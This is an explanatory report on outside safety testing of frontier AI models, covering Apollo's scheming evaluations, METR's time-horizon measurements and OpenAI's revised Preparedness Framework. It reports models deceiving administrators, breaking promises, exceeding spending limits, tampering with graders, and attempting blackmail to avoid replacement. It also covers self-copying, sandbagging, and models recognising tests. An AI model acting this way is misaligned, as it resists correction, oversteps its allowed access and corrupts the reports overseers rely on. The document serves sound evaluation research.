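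Transformer's *OpenAI's new model tried to avoid being shut down* initially reported the 5% and 2% figures without saying that they came from runs in which Apollo had told o1 to pursue its goal at all costs. The author added this a day later. The following month, Salib (2025) wrote in the legal publication Lawfare that two recent evaluations were a reason to worry about losing control of AI. He said that models sometimes lied, disabled oversight and copied themselves, but were not yet smart enough to succeed.

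Apollo made the narrower claim that it had run capability tests, as Greg_Colbourn (2024) reported in *OpenAI's o1 tried to avoid being shut down, and lied about it*. A capability test checks whether a model can do something, while a propensity test measures how readily it does so when nobody has pushed it. In the self-copying scenario, Apollo wanted to know only whether a model could work out that it had to preserve itself to reach its goal. It never told o1 to evade oversight or copy itself.

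Some readers suggested that the models were merely playing the evil AI of science fiction, after training on many such stories. Apollo replied, as quoted in the same post, that a model playing this role could still do real harm once deployed. This addresses the risk well, but not how often a model would take on the role without a prompt that invites it.

Summerfield and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, made the more basic criticism that research on scheming was not yet rigorous enough to support strong claims either way. They compared it with attempts in the 1970s to teach sign language to apes. Those attempts lost credibility when the psychologist Herb Terrace studied recordings of a chimpanzee called Nim and found that the trainers had been cueing the signs without realising it. Researchers who write test scenarios can likewise cue the behaviour they are looking for.

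In many of these studies, researchers give a model one goal and then show it another, so it has to choose between them. A model that keeps to the first may simply be following instructions. Summerfield and colleagues suggested repeating the tests with harmless content, such as telling a model to recommend one dessert and then letting it learn that another is better. If the model wavered in the same way, much of the alarm would be due to the threatening plot. They also objected to contrived plots and to statements that models "understand" they are scheming.

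OpenAI had trained o1 to put a developer's instructions above a user's, and Apollo placed the goal in the developer prompt. So when o1 kept to that goal against a user's wishes, it was partly following its training.

Following orders explains the concealment less well, because a model that was only following orders could have pursued its goal openly. o1 sometimes hid its actions, even without the strong instruction. GPT-4o did none of this in the same scenarios, so the set-up alone does not produce the behaviour. The runs without the strong instruction also provide the kind of comparison that Summerfield and colleagues found lacking in many studies. But they still contained a planted conflict and an easy opportunity to scheme, so the 6% rate for altered data does not apply to ordinary work.

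Apollo thought it unlikely that o1's scheming would lead to a catastrophe, because o1 did not seem capable enough of acting on its own. This was a subjective judgement, and Apollo had not designed its tests to measure that risk. It recommended that companies monitor the chain of thought for scheming when a model works by itself on high-stakes tasks, such as automated AI research.

Apollo's findings did not change OpenAI's ratings. The Safety Advisory Group rated o1 the same as o1-preview in all four categories. None of the categories covered deception as such. The closest was model autonomy, where OpenAI rated o1 Low. The findings did not contradict that rating, since Apollo also considered o1 a weak agent.

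### Lower rates but continued deception in o3

Apollo tested o3 and the smaller o4-mini before their release in April 2025. OpenAI gave its outside testers both early versions and the final candidates, which it had not done for o1. OpenAI (2025) reported in the models' system card that they scored lower than o1 on in-context scheming, but did not publish the rates.

Apollo still found deception, some of it in tasks that looked like ordinary office work. In one scenario, an agent had 100 computing credits, too few for an urgent training job, and was told not to change the limit. It raised the limit to 500. When an administrator asked about the unusual usage, the agent said it had stayed within the original limit and gave a false explanation for its success. In another, o3 could gain administrator rights only by promising not to use a particular tool. It made the promise and then used the tool.

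The complaint about contrived plots applies less to these examples, because it is easy to imagine an agent breaking a spending limit without a story about shutdown or rebellion. Apollo had again strongly pushed the models towards a goal, so the examples do not show how common such behaviour is. In some of its own tests, METR also found o3 tampering with the code that scored its work.

Apollo also found that o3 could sabotage another AI model when explicitly told to, for instance by planting a hidden vulnerability in it. Because o3 was following instructions, the test measured only its skill. Apollo again thought that catastrophic harm from scheming was unlikely, but warned that smaller harms could occur without proper monitoring, such as a model hiding a mistake that left faulty code in use.

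### Apollo's advice on an early Claude Opus 4

Apollo reached a much harsher verdict on an early version of Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had hired it to test. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), Apollo found that this version engaged in more strategic deception than any other leading model it had studied and was much more prone to scheming. It tried to write self-spreading malicious programs, forged legal documents and left hidden notes for future copies of itself. Apollo thought none of these attempts would have worked in practice.

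Apollo did not think this version or o1 could cause a catastrophe. But because this version schemed so often when deception was useful, Apollo advised Anthropic not to deploy it "either internally or externally". The advice applied to the early version, not the one Anthropic released in May 2025.

Anthropic had noticed similar behaviour in its own tests and called the increase over Claude Sonnet 3.7 highly concerning. It attributed most of the problem to the early version's willingness to obey harmful system prompts (standing instructions to the model) like those in Apollo's tests. In most of its prompts, Apollo told the model to pursue a goal "at any cost", and it never used a typical prompt for a helpful and honest assistant. Anthropic also said that artificial details, such as a company called "SocialMedia Co.", made the real risk hard to judge.

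Anthropic then discovered that it had accidentally left out the only training dataset that contained harmful system prompts. It restored the dataset and, because it did not think the omission was the only cause, made several other changes to the training. Anthropic reported that the model very rarely obeyed such prompts afterwards.

Anthropic had a plausible cause for the earlier behavior, a fix and some evidence that the fix worked, but it had no results from Apollo's tests on the final model to compare with the earlier ones. It believed that the model would now behave roughly like others already on the market, based partly on similar scenarios in its own automated audits.

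Those tests also showed that the final model could still behave very badly. In one fictional scenario, Claude Opus 4 was to be replaced, and it learned from emails that the engineer responsible was having an affair. It attempted blackmail in 84% of runs, even when the emails implied that the replacement was more capable and shared its values. Anthropic designed the scenario so that the model could only attempt blackmail or accept being replaced. The final model nearly always described its extreme actions openly, so they do not fit Apollo's definition of scheming, which requires concealment.

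Apollo had found that the early version of Claude Opus 4 could also sandbag, or deliberately underperform, to avoid being withdrawn or losing knowledge. Anthropic therefore checked transcripts from its weapons, cybersecurity and AI-research tests for signs of sandbagging. It found none, except on one question about making influenza. In around 2% of transcripts for that question, the helpful-only model planned to give less detail because the information was harmful. This was a leftover refusal rather than an attempt to hide ability. Anthropic acknowledged that a chain of thought can omit what influenced the answer, so this check could not rule out sandbagging.

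Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, cybersecurity and autonomy. It did not require Anthropic to follow an outside tester's advice on scheming. Anthropic chose ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4 because of CBRN risk.

### Training models not to scheme

In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo tried to train the behaviour away with deliberative alignment, the method OpenAI had already used for o1's safety rules. According to Futurism's *Coming Out of Alignment*, they taught o3 and o4-mini principles that included a ban on covert actions and strategic deception. They counted covert actions, defined as deliberately withholding or distorting information relevant to the task.

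The researchers then tested the models in situations unlike those used in training. Digital Watch's *Researchers for OpenAI and Apollo find scheming behaviour in frontier AI models* reports that the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. The models still failed seriously in rare cases.

The models also became more aware of being tested, and models scheme less when they notice a test, so this awareness may explain some of the improvement. The researchers could investigate this because, unlike Apollo in 2024, they could read the models' chains of thought. Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, gives stronger evidence of a causal link in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025). He reported that removing a model's awareness of the test increased covert behaviour, while adding awareness reduced it. The 0.4% may therefore be too low an estimate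 for real use, though nobody knows by how much.

### Models that recognise a test

This problem looked small when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4. An automated search of 414 audit transcripts found 5 in which the final model seemed to remark that the situation was not real, compared with 7 for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 18 for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4. Most of these remarks came late in a conversation, after Anthropic had seen how the model behaved.

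By November 2025, Hobbhahn was describing a rise from 1–2% in Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 20.6% in experimental models trained with reinforcement learning. Some of these models looked for files that might contain the grading program and reasoned about what would score well.

Apollo soon had this problem in its own tests, and could not produce meaningful results for Claude Opus 4.6, whose system card Anthropic published in February 2026. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, write that the outside evaluator declined to give an assessment because the model said so often that it was being tested. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a critique of the card, objects that Anthropic treated this as a procedural footnote. The objection seems fair, because less than a year earlier Apollo's tests had given Anthropic a clear warning about the early Claude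 Opus 4.

Counting a model's remarks may also understate how often it recognises a test. Heidari and colleagues examined the internal calculations of six openly available models and found a signal in each that separated test questions from ordinary chat messages. Given a random test question and a random chat message, the signal ranked the two correctly more than 70% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign that it recognised a test.

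The internal signal hardly predicted which answers would contain a remark about being tested. The correlation never exceeded 0.19, where 1 is perfect. When the researchers artificially strengthened the test-like signal, though, some models mentioned being tested more often. These models were fairly small, and test questions differ from chat messages in style as well as purpose, so the results may not carry over to the leading models. Even so, they make it unsafe to assume that a model that doesn't mention being tested hasn't noticed the test.

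Researchers disagree about how much it matters whether a model recognises that it is being tested. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they say they are being tested. This seems to conflict with Hobbhahn's account. Both could be right if a model's remarks don't reliably show what it has recognised, as the work by Heidari and colleagues suggests.

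### Reward-seeking during o3's training

A model might also deceive people because it has learned to get high scores from whatever grades its work. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) at Apollo and OpenAI call this reward-seeking. They studied versions of o3 saved at different stages of its reinforcement learning, before safety training, to see what each version did when it believed that its grader rewarded something different from what OpenAI's leaders wanted.

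The researchers taught the models this information through training, because a capable model might recognise it as a test if it appeared in the prompt. They made two copies of each version and trained them on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Both copies then faced a situation much like the one in which Apollo had caught o3 in 2025. Each copy had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool, and could finish the task only by breaking that promise.

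The effect of the grader's supposed wishes is the difference between the two copies:

$$\text{gap} = R(\text{grader wants completion}) - R(\text{grader wants honesty})$$

Here $R$ is the share of runs in which a copy broke its promise. For a version from early in training, $R$ was 40% and 24%, a gap of 16 percentage points. For a late version, it was 87% and 9%, a gap of 78 points. Whether the late version kept its promise therefore depended largely on what it believed the grader wanted. A second test, in which the model could complete its task only by falsifying reports, showed the same pattern.

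The researchers also used harmless questions about programming style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Across 14 coding tests, later versions increasingly followed the grader when it disagreed with users, OpenAI's leaders or an invented European law. Their choices in disputes that did not involve the grader changed much less, so it is unlikely that they had simply become more responsive to everything in the documents. The increase was clear for short programming problems and the broken promises, but weaker and sometimes uncertain in two other sets of tasks.

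The results offer a different explanation for some of the behaviour Apollo had recorded. A model could break a promise without a hidden long-term plan, because training had taught it that finished tasks score well. It could also be honest in a safety test because it expected honesty to score well. OpenAI gave o3 safety training after the stages in this study and before releasing it, so the 87% does not apply to the released model. But safety training may have the same weakness. Højmark and colleagues point out that in the 2025 study, training against scheming carried over to new situations significantly less well when the model had been more aware of its graders during training.

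## METR's short access to o3 and what it could measure

METR, the nonprofit that had tested o1, also tested early versions of o3 before OpenAI released the model in April 2025. It estimated how long a software task o3 could complete by itself and found o3 tampering with the programs that scored its work. METR called the testing time short, and press reports focused on this, but METR had spent at least as long on o3 as on o1-preview or GPT-4.5. Much of the uncertainty in its results came from limits other than time.

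### How METR estimates a time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes with a 50% success rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the measure because individual benchmarks soon became too easy and could not show how much better one model was than another.

The researchers collected 170 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person a few seconds, such as picking out a certain kind of program from four file names. Writing a program that converts data from one format to another takes 56 minutes, and speeding up a tool for testing trading strategies takes eight hours. The researchers timed skilled professionals on most of the tasks and averaged the times of those who succeeded. For 21 tasks, they had to estimate the time themselves. Each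 model then attempted every task about eight times, and the researchers converted the automatic scores into success or failure.

Longer tasks are generally harder for models, so the success rate falls as the human time rises. The researchers describe this fall with a curve:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $p$ is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person time $t$. The horizon $h$ is the task length at which $p$ is one half, and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

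Suppose a model succeeds in 6 of 8 attempts at 30-minute tasks and in 2 of 8 attempts at tasks of four and a half hours. Its odds of success are 3 to 1 on the short tasks and 1 to 3 on the long ones. The curve depends on ratios of task length, so the odds are even at 90 minutes, which is three times 30 minutes and a third of four and a half hours. The horizon is therefore 90 minutes, and $\beta$ is 1.

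The same curve gives the task length for any other success rate. The formula in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) is:

$$t_p = h\left(\frac{1}{p} - 1\right)^{1/\beta}$$

At an 80% success rate, the model in the example can manage tasks of only about 22 minutes (90 × ¼). Kwa and colleagues found a similar gap for real models, whose 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

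A 90-minute horizon refers to the time a person would need for the tasks, and the model usually finishes much faster. The even chance of success is an average over tasks of that length, so the model's chance on a particular task can be much higher or lower. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

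The human times also come from people who are new to the project. When METR had contractors fix problems in its own code, they took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. Nearly all the tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and Kwa and colleagues found that models did worse on "messier" tasks of the same length, such as ones without clear feedback. The horizon therefore measures self-contained technical work. It is relevant to whether a model could act on its own or automate AI research, but hardly at all to whether it could help someone make a pathogen.

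Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, later found a problem with comparing horizons. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), they used the results of 26 models to estimate how hard each task was for an AI. Difficulty hardly rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, but rose fairly steadily outside that range. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes the progress from GPT-4, with a horizon of about 4 minutes, to the models of early 2025 look larger than it was. The problem matters less for o3, whose horizon was well above 30 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian did not dispute that horizons had grown exponentially.

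### o3's horizon

METR estimated a horizon of about 1 hour 30 minutes for o3 and 1 hour 15 minutes for the smaller o4-mini. OpenAI reported both figures in the models' system card, along with METR's finding that the two models were more capable than any public model it had tested and had exceeded its projections. METR did not think the results showed a significant catastrophic risk.

Kwa and colleagues estimated o3's horizon at around 110 minutes in their own analysis. This was clearly above the long-run trend, in which horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The p-value was 0.006, meaning that a model following the trend would land that far from it by chance only about six times in a thousand.

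The figure for o3 was much less certain. METR's published estimate on the original tasks was 94 minutes, with a range of 48 to 165. Most of that uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks, because two tasks that take a person equally long can differ greatly in difficulty for a model. An unusually easy selection raises every model's horizon, so METR can be more confident about how models rank and about the trend than about any one model's horizon.

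METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) re-estimated o3's time horizon nine months after the model's release. METR had expanded the suite to 228 tasks, corrected or removed some faulty ones, and moved to different testing software. The estimate rose by 29%, to 121 minutes, which is well inside the original range. The quick April 2025 estimate therefore held up fairly well as a measure of what o3 could do with an ordinary set-up. The new estimate does not show how much more o3 could have done with a set-up designed to get the most out of it, because METR was improving the tasks and software for all models.

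### How long METR had each model

According to OpenAI's *o1 System Card* of September 2024, METR received an early version of o1-preview on 26 August, o1-mini on 28 August and a later version of o1-preview on 3 September. It stopped testing on 9 September, three days before release. METR had some version of o1-preview for 14 days, but the later one for only six. Some readers at the time mistakenly put its access at about ten days.

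OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* gives METR's access as seven days for GPT-4.5, a large model released in February 2025 without the new reasoning training. For o3, OpenAI wrote that METR's work "spanned 15 days". METR's report on o3 puts it longer, describing work "conducted over only three weeks", as quoted in miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. miclchen's list of access times was partly compiled by an AI model and spot-checked by humans, but its figures for o1-preview, GPT-4.5 and OpenAI's count for o3 match the system cards. The two counts for o3 may differ because METR included preparation or analysis that OpenAI left out.

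| OpenAI model | Release | METR's time before release |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 14 days with an early version, 6 with a later one |
| o1 | December 2024 | No published figure |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 7 days |
| o3 | April 2025 | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Three weeks |

METR therefore had access to o3 for at least as long as it had to o1-preview, and about twice as long as it had to GPT-4.5. OpenAI did not publish how long METR had access to the full o1, so the same comparison isn't possible for that model.

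The impression that METR's access to o3 was unusually short came largely from a TechCrunch article. According to Briefly's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*, which summarizes that article, METR wrote that it had done the evaluation in a relatively short time and with only simple scaffolds. It expected that more effort would bring out better performance. All Global News' *OpenAI Partner Limited Testing Time for O3 AI Model* includes a 27 April correction stating that METR had not meant to suggest it had less time for o3 than for o1.

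In April 2025, shortly before o3's release, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it gave staff and outside groups for safety testing from months to days. The newspaper cited eight people familiar with the process. OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly through automated tests, and that it still tested its models thoroughly for catastrophic risks.

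The published dates fit part of this account. miclchen notes that OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to test GPT-4 about seven months before its launch in March 2023, and that outside testers had versions of GPT-4o for around two and a half months before its launch. These periods cover whole testing programmes, and individual testers may have had much less time. Still, it is plausible that testing time fell from months to weeks or days between 2023 and 2025. That drop had already happened by the time METR tested o1-preview, so METR's figures show no further fall with o3.

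Automation only partly answers the complaint about short access, because people still have to find out why test attempts failed. METR says that the roughly 1,000 attempts used to estimate a time horizon should take about a day in theory. In practice, an evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks because the software breaks, some tasks need repairs, and staff have to check suspicious results by hand. Fifteen days was therefore enough to run METR's standard test on o3, but left little time to improve the set-up or follow up on surprises.

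### What o1 showed about hurried tests

METR's experience with o1-preview and o1 shows that tests without follow-up work can underestimate a model. With METR's basic scaffold, o1-preview struggled to use its tools and respond to feedback, although it wrote good plans and gave other models good advice. METR then built a scaffold in which o1-preview mainly advised another model, and the combination did about as well as the best public model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This small amount of work changed the result substantially. OpenAI reported that METR could not confidently set an upper bound on the model's ability during the period of access. Only a small share of the remaining failures seemed to reflect a real limit of the model.

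METR also tested the model on seven AI research and development tasks. The model made significant progress on two, a slightly worse result than the best public model's. The comparison is imprecise because of the speed of OpenAI's service, since a slow connection can affect results when tasks have a fixed deadline.

OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (December 2024 version) reports that the full o1 had the same problem, even after METR adapted the scaffold again to let it choose among six possible actions at each step. METR estimated that 70% of o1's failures were spurious, meaning they may have had little to do with its ability. If a model fails 60% of its attempts and 70% of those failures are spurious, then 42% of all attempts are spurious failures, and its true success rate could be anywhere between 40% and 82%. METR did not expect every such failure to be easy to fix, but fixing half of them could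 raise the rate to about 61%.

A longer test would have let METR fix more of these failures. OpenAI could also have helped, without delaying the release, by telling METR what format it had used to train o1 to call tools. METR did not know the format, and incorrect tool calls were one of the main spurious failures.

### Limits other than time

Several of the same limits applied to o3. METR used simple scaffolds, so its estimate is closer to a minimum than a maximum. It is hard to know how much this mattered for o3. When METR later compared two testing systems on the original tasks, o3's horizon was 94 minutes in one and 78 in the other, and a statistical test suggested that the difference in its scores was not just chance. METR thought the older system's scaffold had slightly improved o3's performance. On the newer, larger set of tasks, the two systems gave almost the same result for o3. These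 differences are much smaller than those METR saw with o1, but both systems were ordinary set-ups, so the comparison is little help in judging what a determined user could achieve.

OpenAI reported that the results also came from earlier checkpoints of o3 and o4-mini. METR later saw similar cheating in the public version, which is some evidence that the change of version did not affect that finding much.

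Like Apollo with o1, METR could not read o3's chain of thought, so it could not tell whether the model had failed a task by mistake or on purpose.

OpenAI shared only some of its internal results, with explanations to help METR interpret its own findings, but this was still better than testing without that information. When METR tested GPT-4.5 in a single week, its experiments agreed with the results OpenAI had shown it, placing the model between GPT-4o and o1. OpenAI reported that this made METR's findings more robust and that METR saw promise in outside testers verifying a company's internal results. A short test can be much more useful when it checks a larger body of evidence, but the outside tester then depends on the company to choose that evidence fairly, and the selection might omit the most worrying results.

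### How o3 cheated

Some of o3's apparent successes came from reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting the scoring method instead of doing the task. METR detected attempts at reward hacking in roughly 1% of all o3's task runs. One task was to make a calculation run faster on a graphics chip. OpenAI reported that o3 successfully tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 runs of this task, for example by altering the timer to record an impossibly short time.

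OpenAI had already noticed reward hacking in o1-preview during cybersecurity tests, where the model found shortcuts in tasks that were broken or had unclear instructions. o3 went further. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025) describes a task in which o3 searched the running program's memory for the correct answer, which the scoring system had already calculated, and returned it as its own. In another case, o3 redefined "equals" so that the scorer accepted any answer as correct. It also replaced a program that graded coding exercises with one that always gave full marks.

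The cheating rate averaged about 1% but varied widely between tasks. METR found cheating in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, the larger of its two main collections of tasks. The other, RE-Bench, is a set of AI research tasks that each take a person about eight hours. Cheating was more than 43 times as common there, which implies a rate of around 30%. On one RE-Bench task, o3 eventually cheated in every run. METR suggested that cheating was more common on RE-Bench partly because o3 could read the entire scoring program, which made cheating easier and may have drawn the model's attention to it.

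These rates may be too low. For RE-Bench, METR's staff looked for implausibly high scores and read every run in the three groups of tasks where they found cheating. For HCAST, they had another AI model flag suspicious runs and then checked those. METR compared the two methods on runs by an older Claude model. Of the five cases of cheating found in total, the AI monitor missed one and the search for high scores missed two.

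METR also tested whether o3 misunderstood what people wanted. After o3 had planned one of these cheats, METR asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" every time. On some other tasks, it consistently answered that its actions were acceptable. METR then added different instructions to one task and ran each version 20 times. Telling o3 not to cheat, or to solve the task in the intended way, made almost no difference, and it still planned to cheat in most runs. When the instructions presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 cheated in 14 of 20 runs.

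This is fairly strong evidence that o3 could recognise cheating and do it anyway, at least on some tasks, but weaker evidence about how it behaves in real work. METR admitted that its high-stakes wording was contrived and that o3 might have noticed. The model may also have treated the tasks as puzzles in which a clever trick was fair. But METR knew of only one human tester who had cheated in a similar way, even though it paid testers more for better scores. Testers could also have cheated in other ways, such as starting the clock late.

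METR considered the cheating itself relatively harmless because o3 described its tricks openly and the resulting programs usually failed in obvious ways. METR was more worried that a company might respond by punishing every cheat it could detect, which might teach the model to cheat in ways that were harder to notice.

### Why cheating weakens a capability test

METR scored every successful cheat it found as zero, so that the model would not get credit for tasks it did not do. Any cheats METR missed would still inflate the model's score. The zeros could also understate the model's ability, because it might have been able to complete some of those tasks without cheating.

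Suppose a model makes 24 attempts at a task, solves it honestly in 12, cheats successfully in 5 and fails in 7. Its success rate is 50% if the cheats count as failures, 71% if they count as successes and 63% if they are left out. These results can't show which figure is right, because they don't show what the model would have done in those five runs if cheating had been impossible.

Because o3's overall cheating rate was 1%, this choice had little effect on its average score, but it mattered more for long tasks. RE-Bench supplied seven of the 14 tasks in METR's original suite that take people at least eight hours, so o3 cheated most at the task lengths where METR had the fewest tasks. Those long tasks are also the best test of whether a model can do extended research work.

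Every such test assumes that the model is trying to do what the tester asked, and cheating also undermines that assumption. A model that works towards a high score against the tester's wishes might work towards a low score if that served its purpose better. This would be sandbagging, which Apollo had reported in its tests of o3. METR saw nothing in o3's outputs that suggested deliberate sandbagging, but OpenAI noted that outputs might not reveal it and that reliable detection would probably require analysis of the model's internal reasoning.

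An impossibly fast program gives testers a reason to investigate, but a deliberate failure is harder to detect because it looks like any other failure. METR had judged most of o1's failures to be spurious for technical reasons, and deliberate failures could easily go unnoticed among so many accidental ones. There is no evidence that o3's failures in METR's tests were deliberate, and the later, higher estimate of its horizon does not suggest much hidden ability. But METR could not rule out deliberate failure from the outputs alone.

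METR concluded from its work on o3 that "pre-deployment capability testing is not a sufficient risk management strategy by itself", as quoted by Briefly. OpenAI had included a similar point in its GPT-4.5 card. Tests of a fully trained model allow outsiders to give only limited assurances. Stronger assurances might require testing during development, testing for sandbagging and allowing for known gaps in elicitation. More time would help with the elicitation gaps, but an extra month with o3's final answers would still not have shown METR the model's reasoning. Tests just before release also come late, when the company has already built the model and may be using it internally.

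### Access after o3

METR first got indirect access to o3's chains of thought through a small pilot. It wrote instructions for an AI classifier to look for reasoning about cheating, and OpenAI ran the classifier on 2,752 of METR's past queries to o3. OpenAI sent back the 15 highest-scoring cases and 10 chosen at random from the rest. METR confirmed that the classifier had found real reasoning about cheating, which closely matched what o3 had said openly. The reasoning was terse and often not in full sentences, but people could follow it. METR saw only 25 cases, so the pilot showed mainly that outsiders could check a model's reasoning without the company sharing all of it.

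OpenAI gave METR more access for GPT-5. According to miclchen, METR received a first version on 10 July 2025, shared preliminary results on 1 August, and published its report when OpenAI released the model on 7 August. This time METR used AI to review the model's reasoning. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) says this review helped METR determine that GPT-5 was unlikely to be strategically underperforming, and also revealed many cases of cheating.

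OpenAI also answered an "assurance checklist", a set of questions meant to establish whether anything about the model or its training would make METR's results misleading. The answers increased METR's confidence, though their reliability depended on OpenAI's knowledge and candour. The work took three weeks, no longer than METR's own figure for o3, so most of the improvement came from better information, which METR had lacked with o1 and o3.

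Some other outside testers still had only short access. The UK AI Security Institute had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6 before its release in February 2026, by miclchen's count. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, tested early versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for eight days that April. Under the European Union's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most such evaluations.

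METR's tasks had also begun to limit what it could measure. The 2026 suite contained 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated how long the others would take. By May 2026, METR was warning that its estimates of time horizons above 16 hours were unreliable. Longer access would not solve this, because when a model completes nearly all the available tasks, METR has little data for estimating the model's upper limit.

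Cheating became a greater obstacle too. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it had deeper access than it had to o3, but the model's cheating prevented a robust estimate of its ability. With o3, METR could count cheats as failures and still get a usable time horizon. That method works only when cheating is rare enough that how it is scored makes little difference to the estimate.

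METR has since moved beyond testing finished models. *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* proposes to examine what happens inside AI companies, including incidents with their own models, whether their training might hide signs of worse behaviour, and whether AI agents working there could cause serious harm without anyone noticing. METR could not answer these questions by testing a new model for a few weeks, however good its scaffold was.

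Both companies have allowed some of this closer inspection. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff now had access similar to its own employees'. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described agreements with METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays. These arrangements give METR much more to examine than it had with o3, but the companies still decide which evaluators to admit and can withhold some evidence from the public.

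## o3's biology rating under OpenAI's rewritten framework

In April 2025, OpenAI released o3, its first model under version 2 of the Preparedness Framework. The Safety Advisory Group found that o3 was below the High threshold in biology, so the framework did not require OpenAI to prove that its safeguards were strong enough. But OpenAI had been warning since February that its models were close to that threshold, and o3 did better against human experts than o1 had.

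### What changed in version 2

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) deals only with "severe harm", meaning death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. OpenAI tracks an ability if it creates a risk that meets five criteria. The risk must be plausible, measurable, severe and "net new", meaning that people could not cause the same harm with tools from about 2021. The harm must also be either immediate or impossible to remedy.

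| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Tracked categories | Cybersecurity; CBRN weapons; persuasion; model autonomy | Cybersecurity; biological and chemical weapons; AI self-improvement |
| Levels | Low, Medium, High, Critical | High, Critical |
| Condition for releasing a model with High ability | Safeguards reduce the risk to Medium | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |
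| Evidence that safeguards work | Capability tests on the model with its safeguards | A Safeguards Report that assesses each safeguard |

OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a new list of "research categories", which have no thresholds. It argued that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting, a limit it had already run into when testing o1. The list also includes sandbagging, undermining safeguards, long-range autonomy and self-replication. The last two had been part of the model autonomy category, and OpenAI thought their threat models were not yet mature enough for full tracking. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz accepted the nuclear change but wanted OpenAI to keep tracking autonomy because models were improving at it quickly.

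A model now reaches High in biology if it gives novices enough help to create a known biological or chemical threat. A novice is anyone with a basic technical background in a relevant field, and OpenAI compares this help with unlimited use of the tools available in 2021. Under version 1, OpenAI also rated a model High if it enabled an expert to develop a new kind of threat, but under version 2 new threats count only at Critical, and only if they are highly dangerous.

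The definition does not say how many novices the model must enable. Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes about AI companies' safety rules, pointed out in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that it could mean all of them or only 0.01%, which is 100 in a million.

OpenAI dropped the Low and Medium levels because they had not affected its decisions in practice, which is consistent with the case of o1. Mowshowitz still regretted the change, since the four levels had helped people compare models and think about how dangerous Medium was. Under version 2, a model just below High gets the same published result as one far below it.

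### Persuasion

OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework. It had rated o1 Medium in this category on the grounds that the model's arguments were about as persuasive as human writing on the same topics. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) leaves the risk to the company's rules for model behaviour, its restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of influence operations. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that the company no longer saw mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI itself gave a narrower explanation, saying that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions and that persuasion did not fit the framework's criteria, but it did not say which criterion persuasion failed.

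Mowshowitz suspected that persuasion had failed the requirement for immediate or irremediable harm. He argued that harm from a very persuasive model could become impossible to undo, because the people it had persuaded would not want to undo it. Stein-Perlman thought OpenAI was right to remove the category, although he still worried somewhat about manipulation and deception. Mowshowitz's argument concerns models far more persuasive than o1, so it does not show that OpenAI was neglecting a present danger. But OpenAI created the research categories for risks it could not yet measure well, and it did not explain why persuasion did not qualify even for those.

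### Safeguards and the clause on rivals

OpenAI gave two main reasons for the rewrite. It had relied on its models being too weak to cause severe harm, and it expected to soon need safeguards instead. It was also releasing models more often and wanted tests that could keep up, so Version 2 makes automated tests the routine check. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a score set in advance that suggests the model may have reached High. The Safety Advisory Group can also ask for a "deep dive", such as probing by experts or a laboratory study.

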